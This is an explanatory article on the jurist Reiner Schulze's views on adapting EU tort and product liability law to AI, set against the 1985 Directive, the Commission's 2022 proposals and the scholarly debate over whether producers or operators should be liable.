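# Reiner Schulze's positions on adapting EU liability law to artificial intelligence

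## Reiner Schulze and the liability rules in force before the AI debate

Reiner Schulze (born 1948) is a German jurist and legal historian who held a chair of German and European civil law at the University of Münster from 1994 until March 2017. Since 2018 he has also worked on who should pay when an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone or damages their property, and whether the existing rules are adequate. Those rules belong to tort law, or non-contractual liability, which covers compensation for damage that does not depend on a contract between the parties. In the EU they are largely national. The main European exception has long been Directive 85/374/EEC on liability for defective products (the "1985 Directive"), which a new directive of 2024 replaces.

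Most of Schulze's own work concerns contracts. The profile *Reiner Schulze* at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid describes him as a founding member of the European Law Institute and a researcher on the Common European Sales Law, a set of sales rules that the European Commission proposed in 2011. Academia Europaea's *Reiner Schulze* says he was executive director of Münster's Centre of European Private Law from 1997 to 2012. He also knows tort law, though it is a second field for him. The University of Münster's *Professor Dr. Reiner Schulze* lists nine years as a judge at the Higher Regional Court in Hamm and a seat on the supervisory board of the European Centre of Tort and Insurance Law in Vienna. His chapter on the digital age in *The Future of European Private Law* (2023), edited by Janssen, Lehmann and Schulze, has a long part on contract law, divided into four, and a single undivided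 part on tort.

### The colloquia and the problem of joint authorship

Schulze came to AI liability through the Münster Colloquia, a conference and book series that he runs with Sebastian Lohsse, a Münster law professor, and Dirk Staudenmayer. The University of Münster's *Münster Colloquia on EU Law and the Digital Economy* lists ten meetings between 2015 and 2025, two of which, in April 2018 and November 2022, dealt wholly with liability for robots and AI. In the programme of the later one, *Liability for AI* (2022), Staudenmayer presents the Commission's initiatives, nine legal scholars give papers on them, a panel follows with the German justice ministry, the German insurers' association and the European consumer organisation BEUC, and Schulze gives the concluding remarks.

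Staudenmayer heads the contract law unit in the Commission's Directorate-General for Justice and Consumers and is an honorary professor at Münster. A Commission official therefore helps run the forum in which scholars assess the Commission's legislative proposals. The organisers acknowledge this in their introduction to the 2018 papers (Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer, 2019, in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things*), where a footnote states that the introduction expresses "only the personal opinion of the authors" and does not bind the Commission.

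That introduction, which recommends adjusting and combining familiar liability rules, is the text that readers most often meet as Schulze's position. All three men signed it, along with further introductions to later volumes. Schulze's signature is good evidence that he accepted the conclusions, but much weaker evidence that he thought of them or would have put them the same way alone. Three authors tend to settle on wording acceptable to all of them, and one who works for the Commission may prefer to leave open what the Commission has not yet decided.

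Schulze alone wrote the closing chapter of *Die Schadensersatzhaftung* (2022), a volume edited by Arroyo Vendrell, Gsell and Kindl that grew out of a German-Spanish conference in Madrid in October 2021. The chapter compares the German and Spanish law of damages and ends with seven points on future EU rules for AI. Half a dozen of its footnotes cite the joint introduction in support of Schulze's own argument, so there is little doubt that he shares the introduction's view on those points.

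The tone differs in places. In 2019 the three authors called it "far from sure" whether and how far strict liability, which requires no carelessness, was the right tool for AI, though they viewed it more favourably later in the same text. Writing alone, Schulze saw good reasons for the EU to introduce it. He may have become more confident in the meantime, or he may have been the keenest of the three all along. The solo chapter also calls for caution because it was written to look back on a conference, so parts of it relay other speakers' arguments, which count as Schulze's only where he adopts them.

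### Fault, strict liability and product liability

Fault liability arises only if the defendant acted intentionally or carelessly. A cyclist who rides into a pedestrian while looking at a phone must pay for the injury, but owes nothing if they were paying attention and could not have avoided the collision. Schulze explains in the volume edited by Arroyo Vendrell and colleagues that this principle dominates both the German and the Spanish civil codes. The German code sometimes softens it with a rebuttable presumption, under which the court presumes that the defendant was careless unless the defendant proves otherwise.

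Under strict liability, people answer for a risk they created or control, even if they were not careless. If a pet dog bites the postman, the owner pays, however well the owner trained it. The German civil code's chapter on torts imposes liability without fault only on keepers of animals, with an exception for working animals. Outside that chapter, strict liability has expanded enormously. Lohsse and colleagues take the steam train as their typical early case, because its sparks endangered the fields and forests along the line. Legislators later extended strict liability to cars, aircraft and nuclear power stations. They often made insurance compulsory and capped the sums payable so that insurers could carry the risk.

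Product liability is the producer's liability for damage caused by a defect in a product, without proof of fault. If the handle of a new kettle snaps and the boiling water scalds the cook, the producer must pay even if the factory took every reasonable care. But the cook has to prove that the kettle was defective, a requirement that doesn't apply to the postman's claim over the dog. If a kettle without a defect scalds someone, the producer owes nothing.

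These rules are not specific to any technology. Wagner, in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (2022), points out that the same rules apply to horse-drawn coaches and motor vehicles, and that the makers and users of autonomous systems are already subject to them. But victims may still struggle to meet the conditions of a claim when the damage is caused by software or by a machine that keeps learning.

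### The 1985 Directive, step by step

Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, traces the Directive from Commission discussions in the late 1960s, through drafts of 1976 and 1979, to its adoption in July 1985. The dispute was over whether producers should be liable only for negligence, and industry feared a flood of claims. Hans-Claudius Taschner, the Commission official in charge, took inspiration from Roger Traynor, a judge of the California Supreme Court. Traynor had argued that an injury can overwhelm one consumer, while a manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost over the price of all its goods.

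The resulting compromise gave Taschner a directive whose second recital refers to liability without fault, but it also gave industry several provisions that move toward fault-based liability. Taschner insisted for decades that the regime was strict, while Wagner thinks its definition of a defect contains essential parts of a negligence test. The disagreement matters for AI because the elements closest to negligence give a producer the most room to argue that nobody could have known about the problem.

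Article 2 defines products as all movables, including those built into another object or a building, and expressly includes electricity. According to Schulze's 2022 chapter, the prevailing view was that software counted as a product only if it was embodied in a data carrier, so liability for purely virtual systems still needed regulation. On that view, a program is a product when supplied on a disc but not when downloaded, although a fault in the code is equally dangerous either way. The maker of a robot or a self-driving car can still be liable for the whole machine. Lohsse and colleagues raise the harder case of a programmer whose coding mistake causes damage through someone else's connected device.

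Schulze had worked on the Directive before the first AI colloquium. He is one of eight authors of the chapter "Product Liability Directive" in *European Product Liability* (2016), a volume edited by Piotr Machnikowski that examines the law "in the Era of New Technologies". Wagner relies on the chapter for the Directive's history, and the 2019 introduction refers readers to it on this question of software and movables. Because the chapter has eight authors, it is even weaker evidence of Schulze's own views than the introduction is.

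Article 3 allows the victim to sue the maker of the finished product, of a component or of a raw material. Anyone who sells the item under their own brand also counts as a producer, as does the firm that imported it into the Community. If the victim cannot identify any of these, the supplier is liable unless it names the producer or its own supplier within a reasonable time. Schulze doubts that this scheme carries over easily to AI, which firms often sell in separate parts and keep changing through updates and online services. Someone may buy a device from one company while a second supplies the program and a third the data. He asks whether a form of liability designed in the industrial age is good enough for producers of AI.

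A product is defective under Article 6 if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, taking into account all the circumstances, including how the producer presented it, the uses one could reasonably expect and when the producer put it into circulation. A later and better model does not make the older one defective. Fixing the assessment at the moment of sale does little harm for a kettle, whose behaviour does not change afterwards, but the behaviour of a learning system does change. Schulze traces the unpredictability of such systems mainly to their capacity to develop behaviour that nobody laid down in advance, which separates them from conventional software. If a household robot is harmless on delivery but becomes dangerous after a year in its owner's home, the victim could argue that it was defective from the start, because a robot able to learn dangerous behaviour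 was never safe enough. The producer would answer that the robot was as safe as people could expect on the relevant date.

**Proof.** Article 4 requires the victim to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. The problem here is more the evidence than the wording. Lohsse and colleagues describe a "smart" irrigation pump that uses field sensors and cloud-based AI to control watering autonomously. If it floods a neighbour's cellar, the cause might be a broken sensor, a lost connection, a coding mistake or something the system inferred from earlier weather. The neighbour must show that the sued company's product was defective and that this defect caused the flood. Lohsse and colleagues write that finding the cause may be difficult or even impossible in a system with many layers and suppliers. Schulze's later chapter adds that autonomous systems become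 even less predictable when several of them interact.

**Damage.** Article 9 covers death, personal injury and damage to property other than the defective product. Property damage counts only if the property is of a type ordinarily intended for private use and the victim mainly used it that way. The victim bears the first €500 of a property loss. So the neighbour in the example could recover for a ruined sofa, but the farmer whose crop drowned would have no claim under the Directive. The article does not mention lost or corrupted data, an obvious harm from faulty software. Article 16 allows a Member State to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect.

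**Defences.** The producer escapes liability under Article 7 by proving one of the following:

- the producer did not put the product into circulation;
- the defect probably did not exist at that time and arose later;
- the producer neither made the product for an economic purpose nor supplied it in the course of business;
- the defect resulted from compliance with mandatory public rules;
- scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect;
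- in the case of a component, the fault lay in the design of the finished product or in the instructions of its maker.

Two of these defences suit the producer of a learning system well. The producer can argue that the defect arose later, through learning or an update, or that no one could have discovered it. The second argument is known as the development-risk defence, and Article 15 lets Member States drop it. How far it would protect an AI producer depends largely on how one describes the defect. If the defect is the exact manoeuvre that injured the victim, perhaps nobody could have foreseen it. The defence looks much weaker if the defect is that learning systems sometimes do unexpected and harmful things, which engineers have known for years.

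The victim has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. In any case, the claim expires ten years after the producer put the item into circulation. That date is much harder to determine for a program that its maker rewrites every few weeks than for a kettle.

### What national law adds

A victim whose claim fails under the Directive can still turn to national tort law. German courts have developed a second, fault-based form of producer liability from the civil code and reversed the burden of proof to help the victim. Schulze thinks this reversal can also apply to makers of robots and possibly to operators, meaning the people who run a system, control its use and benefit from it.

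Claims against operators depend entirely on national law, since the 1985 Directive covers only producers and those who stand in for them. Producer liability does not fill this gap, even though autonomous systems shift control from users to producers, as Buiten (2022) observes. Operators still choose where and how much to use a system, and a machine can do damage without being defective. In Germany, the keeper of a car is strictly liable for harm it causes on the road, and the Road Traffic Act now has special provisions on autonomous vehicles. Someone hurt by a delivery robot on the pavement may have no such rule to rely on and have to prove that its operator was careless.

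## The 2019 introduction: adjust familiar liability rules and combine them

Lohsse and colleagues finished their introduction in the months after the colloquium of April 2018, while the EU institutions were still considering whether to legislate. The European Parliament had asked the Commission for a law on robots in February 2017, and that October the European Council invited the Commission to put forward a European approach to AI. The Commission launched an expert group with two branches, one for the 1985 Directive and one for liability for new technologies in general, and published a communication on AI two weeks after the colloquium, but it had not yet proposed any rules. In their thirteen-page introduction, they raise far more questions than they answer.

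### Two sources of risk

The three authors trace the legal difficulty to the unpredictability of self-learning systems and the complexity of connected devices such as the irrigation pump, which involve many firms. Unpredictability mainly weakens fault claims, since someone who could not have foreseen an accident was probably not careless. Complexity makes causation harder to prove, which is a wider problem because victims normally have to prove it under strict liability too.

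The three authors also expect clear liability rules to help the economy. Businesses could work out what risks they run and how much insurance to buy, and people would be more willing to use AI if they trusted that they would be compensated fairly and quickly after an accident. For the same economic reasons, they warn against liability rules that would deter producers from selling smart products or users from buying them.

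The three authors think the digital revolution may have brought tort law to a turning point like the one that came with the steam train. But they doubt that adding another type of strict liability would be enough this time, or even that strict liability suits AI at all. They write that lawyers must therefore ask whether the risks of the digital age need "completely new answers".

### Why the rules should be European

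The three authors argue for European rules by ruling out national laws and an international convention. National laws would differ and create barriers to trade in smart products, which increasingly cross borders. Their example, which they call banal, is Amazon's Echo Dot loudspeaker, the best-selling item on Amazon.com over the previous Christmas season. They think an international convention would be best in theory but consider it unrealistic, since China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 and the United States sees little role for government as a regulator.

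This argument is stronger for producers than for operators. A producer sells the same loudspeaker in every Member State and would save money if one law applied to it everywhere. Someone who runs delivery robots in a single city mostly needs to know the law of one country. The three authors acknowledge that strict liability has so far developed mainly in national law, and partly through international agreements, and that the EU would be trying something new.

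De Franceschi and Schulze (2019), in *Digital Revolution*, make the same case in their introduction to the papers of a conference held in northern Italy a week after the Münster colloquium. They too find national solutions inadequate, prefer global ones in principle and doubt that the economic interests of countries such as China and the USA would allow them. Some of the wording is nearly identical, including the remark that the digital world is less cross-border than borderless. Only Schulze signed both texts, so the argument for European rules is probably his own, or at least one he was happy to repeat without a Commission official as co-author. The 2019 introduction also has a part on liability for AI, with headings for new risks, product liability and operator's liability, in the same order as the three-author text.

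### Whether software fits the 1985 Directive

For producers' liability, the obvious starting point is the 1985 Directive, but its definition of products leaves it unclear whether software is covered. The three authors raise the same question about data. If a map service sends a self-driving car an outdated speed limit, the car and its software may both work as intended, and only the data is wrong.

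The three authors don't settle either question. They say the existing text could be interpreted more broadly or amended, and that the legislator should consider amending it where broader interpretation falls short. The expert group's work on the Directive followed the same order, since the Commission wanted the group to help draw up guidance on the existing provisions and to assess whether they were adequate.

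### Why product liability is not enough

A better definition of "product" would still leave a gap, because many of the risks of AI depend on how, and how much, people use it. The three authors write that such risks "can hardly be traced back to a defect". Suppose two companies buy the same well-made delivery robots. One runs them at night, the other all day on a pavement beside a school. The second company will cause more accidents even though its robots are no worse, and its victims may have no defect on which to base a claim.

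Road traffic law already deals with this problem. The three authors observe that lawyers generally regard the strict liability of a car's user or operator as necessary in addition to the manufacturer's product liability. They see no reason for this to change when the car drives itself. A fast-moving car in a town is dangerous whoever or whatever is steering it, and the person who puts it on the road decides how often it is used.

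AI also differs from ordinary cars in that the danger it poses changes after the sale. A self-driving car depends on outside services for information about the road, traffic and weather, and each of these services can interfere with its behaviour. The system also keeps changing as it learns, which the 1985 Directive does not fully cover because it focuses on the moment of sale.

The argument from use also needs a premise about danger. Kitchen knives cause more injuries the more people use them, but hardly anyone wants cooks to be strictly liable. Cars get special treatment because they are unusually dangerous. The argument therefore supports strict liability only for AI systems that create a comparable danger, and the three authors run into this difficulty when they try to imagine a general rule.

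Operators can object that a self-learning system may be a "black box" whose behaviour even they cannot predict. It seems harsh to make them pay for an accident they could neither foresee nor prevent, particularly if they followed the instructions and bought the system from a reputable firm.

Schulze and his two co-authors find this objection "highly doubtful". The operator created the increased risk by continuously running the system and benefited from doing so, which is the ordinary reasoning behind strict liability. Nobody can fully predict what a dog will do either, and the law treats that as a reason to make the owner pay. If the operator did not pay for an unforeseeable accident and no producer was liable, the loss would fall on the victim, who may have been just as unable to foresee it and had no share in the benefits. The operator can at least use the system less or buy insurance.

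The reply rebuts the excuse, but it does not show that the operator should pay instead of the producer. The producer also created the risk, profited from selling the system and may still control it through updates. The three authors know they have not solved this problem. They say legislators must decide who should ultimately bear the cost and coordinate the operator's liability with the responsibility of producers and of the many firms that supply data. The choice between producer and operator later became a separate dispute.

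They are also more confident that operators should be strictly liable than that the EU should impose this liability. The EU has traditionally been reluctant to legislate on tort law, and the three authors leave open whether it can stay reluctant now that digital products matter so much to the internal market.

### One general rule or separate rules for each sector

Strict liability for operators could be one general provision or separate rules for cars, medical devices and other sectors. The three authors find models for both approaches in national law and in academic drafts of a European tort law.

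A general provision would adapt more easily to new technology and help courts apply the law uniformly, but it would be vague. Legislators would have to decide whether the rule covers "artificial intelligence" or "autonomous systems", define the term, and describe how extraordinary a risk must be before strict liability applies. That description might be so loose that people are strictly liable for every use of AI in a smartphone, or so tight that it leaves out dangerous technology invented later.

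Sector rules could build on legislators' long experience with road vehicles and medical products, and would fit better with the existing law in each field. But the law would always lag behind the technology, because officials need time to evaluate a new risk, politicians to debate it and parliaments to legislate.

Vague general rules mostly hurt operators and insurers, who cannot tell in advance what they will have to pay for. A delay in legislation mostly hurts the first victims of a new device, who would have to rely on fault or product liability until the legislator acted. The three authors describe both disadvantages but do not say how much weight each deserves.

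### What the three authors leave open

Several of the remaining questions could change the character of the liability. One is whether producers or operators should escape liability by showing that they took certain precautions, such as meeting all safety standards or installing every update. If such a defence were broad, "strict" liability would start to resemble fault liability with the burden of proof reversed. The required precautions would also be hard to define for a system that develops harmful behaviour nobody could foresee when it came onto the market. Schulze and his co-authors therefore want liability law to take account of the safety legislation that lays down technical standards.

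They also leave open what the victim would have to show. The law could require a defect or wrongful behaviour, or treat the damage itself as enough. It would also have to allocate the burden of proof for each relevant fact. These details may matter more to the owner of the flooded cellar than the name of the liability regime.

The three authors also consider which losses should count, mentioning death, injury, damage to property and financial loss as possible dividing lines. They ask whether companies should receive compensation as well as individuals. They also raise the possibility of a minimum threshold to exclude small claims and a cap on the amount payable, both of which would make the risk easier to insure. Insurance is one of the few points on which they take a firm position. They argue that strict liability for mobile autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars or devices in homes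 and medical care, will probably not survive without adequate voluntary or compulsory cover.

### The conclusion and the earlier doubts

The three authors conclude that "a careful readjustment of traditional concepts of liability will probably be sufficient" and that completely new concepts do not seem necessary. They list fault liability, strict liability in certain sectors, product liability and vicarious liability (under which one person answers for another's acts), together with compulsory insurance and compensation funds. Because none of these will probably be enough alone, they recommend combining them in several layers, with a different combination for each sector.

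In a layered system, the operator of a self-driving car might be strictly liable to an injured pedestrian, and compulsory insurance would pay. If a defect caused the accident, the producer would be liable too, and the insurer could try to recover its payment from the producer. A mechanic who had carelessly damaged a sensor would still be liable for fault, and a fund could help if the operator had no insurance. These liability rules, insurance schemes and funds already exist in some form, so the main task is deciding how to combine them.

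This conclusion, which gives strict liability a limited place among several instruments, is compatible with the authors' early doubts about it. In between, they also make a fairly good case for holding operators strictly liable, based on road traffic law.

The other early question, whether the digital age needs completely new answers, gets much less attention. The three authors answer it by referring to the colloquium's discussions, and do not describe a new concept or explain why one would fail. Their strongest evidence is indirect. If the reasons for making the keeper of an ordinary car liable apply equally to the operator of a driverless one, at least one important case needs no new theory.

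The conclusion is also easier to defend because the list of traditional concepts is so long. It includes compulsory insurance and compensation funds, so a legislator could change a great deal and still be readjusting familiar concepts. The preference for sector rules is harder to explain. The three authors describe the drawbacks of both approaches, then choose sector rules without returning to the danger that these will always be late.

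### The Parliament and electronic persons

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the resolution that asked the Commission to propose legislation, was more pessimistic about existing law. It argued that the more autonomous robots become, the less they can be treated as simple tools in the hands of a manufacturer, owner or user. It concluded that the traditional rules "will not suffice" once a robot can make autonomous decisions, because they would not identify who must pay.

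The European Parliament's proposed remedies are less radical than this diagnosis. It asked the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management approach", which would place liability on the person best able to minimise the risk and deal with its effects. It suggested compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a fund for damage that no insurance covers. It also wanted responsibility to reflect how much instruction and training people had given the robot. All of this could fit within the readjustment that the 2019 introduction recommends.

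The exception is a proposal to examine a special legal status for robots "in the long run", under which the most sophisticated ones could become "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. A robot has no money of its own, so the status would help victims only if somebody provided assets or insurance to cover its liability, and those can pay victims without making the robot a legal person. The Parliament listed the idea as one option to explore and said that, at least for the present, responsibility must lie with a human.

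The three authors call the Parliament's requests "far-reaching" but never mention electronic persons. They can hardly have overlooked the idea, because Mady Delvaux is listed as a panellist in the programme of the colloquium, the University of Münster's *Liability for Robotics and in the Internet of Things* (2018). She was rapporteur (the member responsible for the text) for the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which preceded the resolution. They probably left the idea out because it did not interest them, but in doing so they reject the best-known new concept of the time without giving a reason.

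### Three regimes for three kinds of failure

Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner, private law scholars who also study the law's social context, offer a more developed alternative. In *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* (2024), they write that nobody is liable under current law when an autonomous algorithm makes a harmful mistake and the people involved did nothing wrong. This is too broad, since producers are liable for defective products without fault and keepers of cars are strictly liable. But current law does have gaps, particularly where the victim has only lost money.

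Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, propose a different regime for each of three situations:

- A person delegates a task to an algorithm, which makes a wrongful decision. The user pays, much as an employer pays for an employee's mistake. Their example is a Hong Kong investor who lost over $20 million in one day when a computer traded on his behalf.
- People and software work so closely together that nobody can say which of them erred, as when journalists search a mass of leaked documents with an algorithm and accuse an innocent company. The participants are all liable. The victim would normally sue the producer, which could then recover part of the money from the others according to their control and economic benefit.
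- Many algorithms interact and cause damage together, as in the American "flash crash" of 2010, when similarly programmed trading systems reinforced one another. A fund pays, and the industry finances it.

Much of this is already on the three authors' list, which includes vicarious liability and compensation funds. The new element is limited legal capacity for algorithms, which would let the law treat an algorithm as having breached a duty. In the second situation, the law would attribute the wrongful act to the human-machine group as a whole. García-Micó, reviewing the English edition of the book, writes that most legal scholars doubt that current legal systems can deal with damage caused by algorithms. The three authors could accept that, since they defend the traditional concepts but expect the rules to change.

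Beckers and Teubner raise a serious objection to organising liability by sector. Legislators tend to act on technologies that are politically controversial, and industries differ in their power to lobby. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car might then have a strict liability claim while a hospital patient injured by an algorithm had none, although the two deserve equal treatment. The three authors worry that sector rules will come late, but some sectors might never get them. Beckers and Teubner's three regimes, however, require a court to work out whether the damage came from one algorithm, a human-machine group or a network, and in a complicated case the victim may be unable to prove which it was.

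The two approaches differ most over strict liability. Beckers and Teubner think it would unfairly burden operators for risks that programmers or producers had created. In the investor's case, it would also make the user pay for any financial loss the algorithm caused, even if its decision was lawful, and markets produce such losses every day. That is a good reason to ask whether the algorithm did something wrong. The three authors have no ready answer to this point, and they leave open whether strict liability should cover financial loss at all. The reason is much weaker when a delivery robot breaks someone's leg. The victim is then better off with a rule like the one for cars, under which no one has to decide whether the robot behaved wrongfully.

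## The Commission's two proposals and the Münster debate, 2020 to 2023

In November 2019, the new technologies branch of the Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*. It recommended strict liability for operators of technology that can typically cause significant harm, at least outside private premises. The experts were thinking mainly of vehicles, drones and robots heavy and fast enough to hurt a passer-by. In one of their examples, a robot carrying heavy parts around a factory leaves its path because of a sensor malfunction and hits someone on the street. Under the proposed rule, the victim would not have to prove that anyone at the factory was careless. The experts did not want the same rule for smart home appliances, and they doubted that it suited surgical or industrial robots,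 which stay in one place and endanger few people, most of whom can rely on a contract or a workers' compensation scheme.

The 2019 introduction based its case for operator liability on how people use AI, but it lacked a test of how dangerous a system must be. The experts supply one, starting from the principle that victims of similar dangers deserve similar claims. Under their test, a new technology calls for strict liability only if its risks are comparable to those already subject to it.

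Otherwise the two texts are close. The experts want fault liability, strict liability and product liability to continue side by side, and think no single solution can cover every risk. Both texts reject legal personality for machines, but only the experts explain why. They argue that if a driverless car had to pay from its own assets and these ran out, victims would pursue whoever benefited from the car.

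The experts also distinguish frontend from backend operators. A frontend operator, such as the owner of a self-driving car, decides when and where to use the system. A backend operator continuously shapes how it works, for instance by supplying map data and software updates. If a system has both, the experts would place strict liability on the one with more control over the risk. The backend operator of a car may well be its manufacturer, so "operator liability" can fall on the producer.

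Producers would also be liable for defects caused by updates they control, and would lose the development-risk defence. Where appropriate, they would have to build in a function that records what the system does. If the records were missing, the court would presume the fact that the records should have helped the victim prove.

### The Parliament's draft regulation

The European Parliament's resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (October 2020) contains a complete draft regulation on claims against operators. The Parliament had become less pessimistic about existing law since 2017. It saw no need for a complete revision of the liability rules, considered legal personality for AI unnecessary and compared the operator to the owner of a car.

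The draft would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. They could avoid liability only by proving force majeure, not by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. An annex would list every high-risk system, and the Commission would review the list at least every six months.

This list is a compromise between the general provision and the sector rules that the three authors had compared. Operators would know in advance whether strict liability applied to them, but dangerous systems could still cause accidents before the Commission listed them. The Parliament therefore also wanted strict liability for unlisted systems that had repeatedly caused serious harm. If the Commission then added such a system to the list, the change would apply retroactively from the first proven serious incident. That would help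 the early victims, but operators and insurers would lose the certainty that the list was supposed to give them.

The draft capped compensation at €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for damage to property and certain immaterial harm. These limits applied to each operation of a system, however many people it hurt. Suppose the list included driverless minibuses, and one of them injured ten passers-by who each lost €400,000. Their losses would total €4 million, twice the cap, so each would receive €200,000 under the regulation and have to seek the rest elsewhere, perhaps from the producer, if the vehicle was defective.

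For all other AI systems, the operator would be liable for fault, which the court would presume unless the operator proved that they had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates. The three authors had asked in 2019 whether such a defence would turn strict liability into fault liability with a reversed burden of proof. The Parliament avoided this problem by allowing the defence only where liability already depended on fault.

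Frontend and backend operators would each owe the victim the whole sum, and would then divide the cost according to their control over the risk. Victims would find this easier than the experts' rule, because they would not have to find out which operator had more control. But a backend operator who was also a producer would fall under the 1985 Directive, so a victim who sued the producer would still have to prove a defect.

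### The Commission turns to producers and proof

On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives. One would replace the 1985 Directive and bring software clearly within product liability. The other was the AI Liability Directive, *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence* (2022), which never became law. The Commission's *Liability Rules for Artificial Intelligence* presents this directive as the answer to the Parliament's request. But the Parliament had asked for a regulation making some operators strictly liable, and the Commission proposed a directive about evidence.

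According to the European Parliament's *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence (AI Liability Directive)*, a summary of the proposal, the aim was to give victims of AI the same protection as victims of other products. The proposal would have helped victims prove fault-based claims already available under national law, but would not have created new claims. Member States could have adopted rules more favourable to victims.

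Suppose a bank's AI system automatically rejects a woman's mortgage application and she loses the deposit on a flat. She suspects that the bank fed the system irrelevant data about her. Credit scoring is a high-risk use under the AI Act, the EU's safety regulation for AI, which was still a draft in 2022.

She would first rely on Article 3, under which the court could order the bank to disclose what it knew about the system if she presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court would protect trade secrets where necessary. If the bank disobeyed, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care unless the bank proved otherwise. The right to disclosure covered only high-risk systems.

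Article 4 would then help her connect the bank's breach with the system's decision. Outsiders can rarely show how a particular mistake affected the output of a complex program, so the court would presume the connection if three conditions were met:

- the woman had proved the bank's fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3, and the duty in question was directly intended to prevent this kind of damage;
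- it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the system's output, or its failure to produce one;
- she had proved that the output, here the rejection, caused her damage.

The presumption covers only the causal link between the bank's fault and the rejection. She would still have to prove that the rejection cost her the deposit, and she could recover it only if national law compensates purely financial loss in such a case, which many legal systems do only in limited circumstances.

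The conditions also varied with the defendant. The provider of a high-risk system, roughly its manufacturer, faced the presumption only after breaching one of several listed duties under the AI Act, such as those on training data, human oversight and cybersecurity. A professional user of such a system faced it after ignoring the instructions or supplying irrelevant data. If the system was not high-risk, the court first had to find that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving the connection. Private users faced the presumption only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation or failed to set conditions they were required and able to set.

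Wagner finds it odd that the list of duties is closed for providers of high-risk systems but apparently open for their users. He also doubts that the directive was worth its complexity. Manufacturers would already have faced similar disclosure duties and presumptions under the product liability proposal, and users could avoid the presumption fairly easily by following the instructions. He thinks the directive mattered mainly for harm that product liability does not cover, such as damage to business property, discrimination and purely financial loss.

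The Commission's proposal offered much less to someone hit by a delivery robot than the Parliament's draft did. Under the draft, the operator would have been strictly liable or would at least have had to disprove fault. Under the Commission's proposal, the victim still had to prove that the operator was careless, unless the operator refused to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If nobody had been careless, the easier rules of proof would not have helped the victim.

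The Commission left open the possibility of strict liability. Article 5 required it to examine, five years after the deadline for national implementation, whether operators of certain AI systems should be liable without fault. The Commission also postponed the question of compulsory insurance. One argument for waiting was that highly autonomous technology was still very rare, as the Parliament itself had conceded. But the delay would have disadvantaged the victims of any accidents in the meantime.

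### The colloquium and the 2023 introduction

The seventh Münster Colloquium took place on 17 and 18 November 2022, seven weeks after the Commission published its proposals. In the programme, the University of Münster calls it the first expert event on them. Producer or operator liability was one of four themes. CR-online's *Expert Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence in the EU* lists five of the nine scholars who spoke as members of the 2019 expert group: Georg Borges, Eugenia Dacoronia, Bernhard Koch, Gerald Spindler and Christiane Wendehorst. Staudenmayer therefore presented the Commission's turn towards producers to several people who had helped recommend strict liability for operators. Frederico Oliveira da Silva of the consumer organisation BEUC was on the panel, and in his published contribution he calls the AI proposal "an obstacle course for consumers".

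Schulze's contribution to the 2023 volume is the introduction, "Liability for AI", written jointly by three authors, with a subtitle that begins "Opening a new chapter". His concluding remarks do not have a separate chapter. The introduction is twenty pages long, 50% longer than the 2019 introduction. According to the contents list of the University of Münster volume, it starts with the specific challenges of AI and lists a "holistic", a "targeted" and a "coherent" approach under the heading "Other options?". It then covers the themes of the colloquium, including product liability and operator liability, and ends with an outlook.

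The full title presents the proposals as a new stage in a longer process of adapting private law, which fits the earlier preference for readjusting familiar rules. Neither the title nor the headings show which approach the three authors favoured, or whether they thought the Commission was right to postpone strict liability for operators.

### Producer or operator?

Wagner is the firmest opponent of strict liability for operators in this debate. He had written on robot liability for the 2019 Münster volume, and in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* he fully welcomes the Commission's turn to producers. His main reason is that the user of an autonomous system has little influence on how it behaves, so making the user of a driverless car pay for an accident is like making bus passengers pay for a crash. The manufacturer designs the system and can keep improving it through updates, so in his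 view liability should give it the incentive to prevent harm.

Wagner argues that manufacturers can charge more for heavier use, much as insurers set premiums for cars. This is his answer to the objection that operators still decide how much to use a system.

The bus comparison works for a commuter in a driverless taxi, but a company with two hundred delivery robots looks more like the bus company. The pricing argument has a bigger problem, because it works only if the manufacturer pays for the extra accidents that heavier use causes. Wagner wants to keep the requirement of a defect, so the manufacturer's prices would not include the cost of accidents that occur without one. Victims would bear that cost unless national law made the operator strictly liable. Wagner accepts such national rules and thinks they already cover technology with a high risk of injury, which is convincing for cars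 in Germany but less so for robots on the pavement.

The expert group had considered the same argument about control. It acknowledged that the producer of a self-driving car may be able to prevent accidents most cheaply, but pointed out that the owner still chooses when, where and why to use the car and benefits directly from using it. It added that if producers had to insure the operation of the cars, owners would pay for this through higher prices anyway. It then makes sense to ask whom the victim can find and sue most easily, and the European Parliament thought this would often be the operator.

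Borges and Spindler joined in giving these reasons as members of the group, although a joint report is limited evidence of what each thought. Both returned to the question in the 2023 volume, where Borges has a section headed "Operator or manufacturer as liability addressee?" and Spindler asks "Strict liability only for producers?".

In 2022, Koch, Wendehorst, Borghetti and four other scholars signed a more cautious text, *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation*. They would consider strict liability only for AI that is inherently dangerous to use. This liability would normally fall on the keeper, who controls the system and benefits from it. For other AI, they suggest presuming a breach of duty, partly because designers and producers are often better placed to avoid the risk and should have to show that they took proper care. They also ask why someone hit by a self-driving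 car should have an easier claim than someone hit by an ordinary one.

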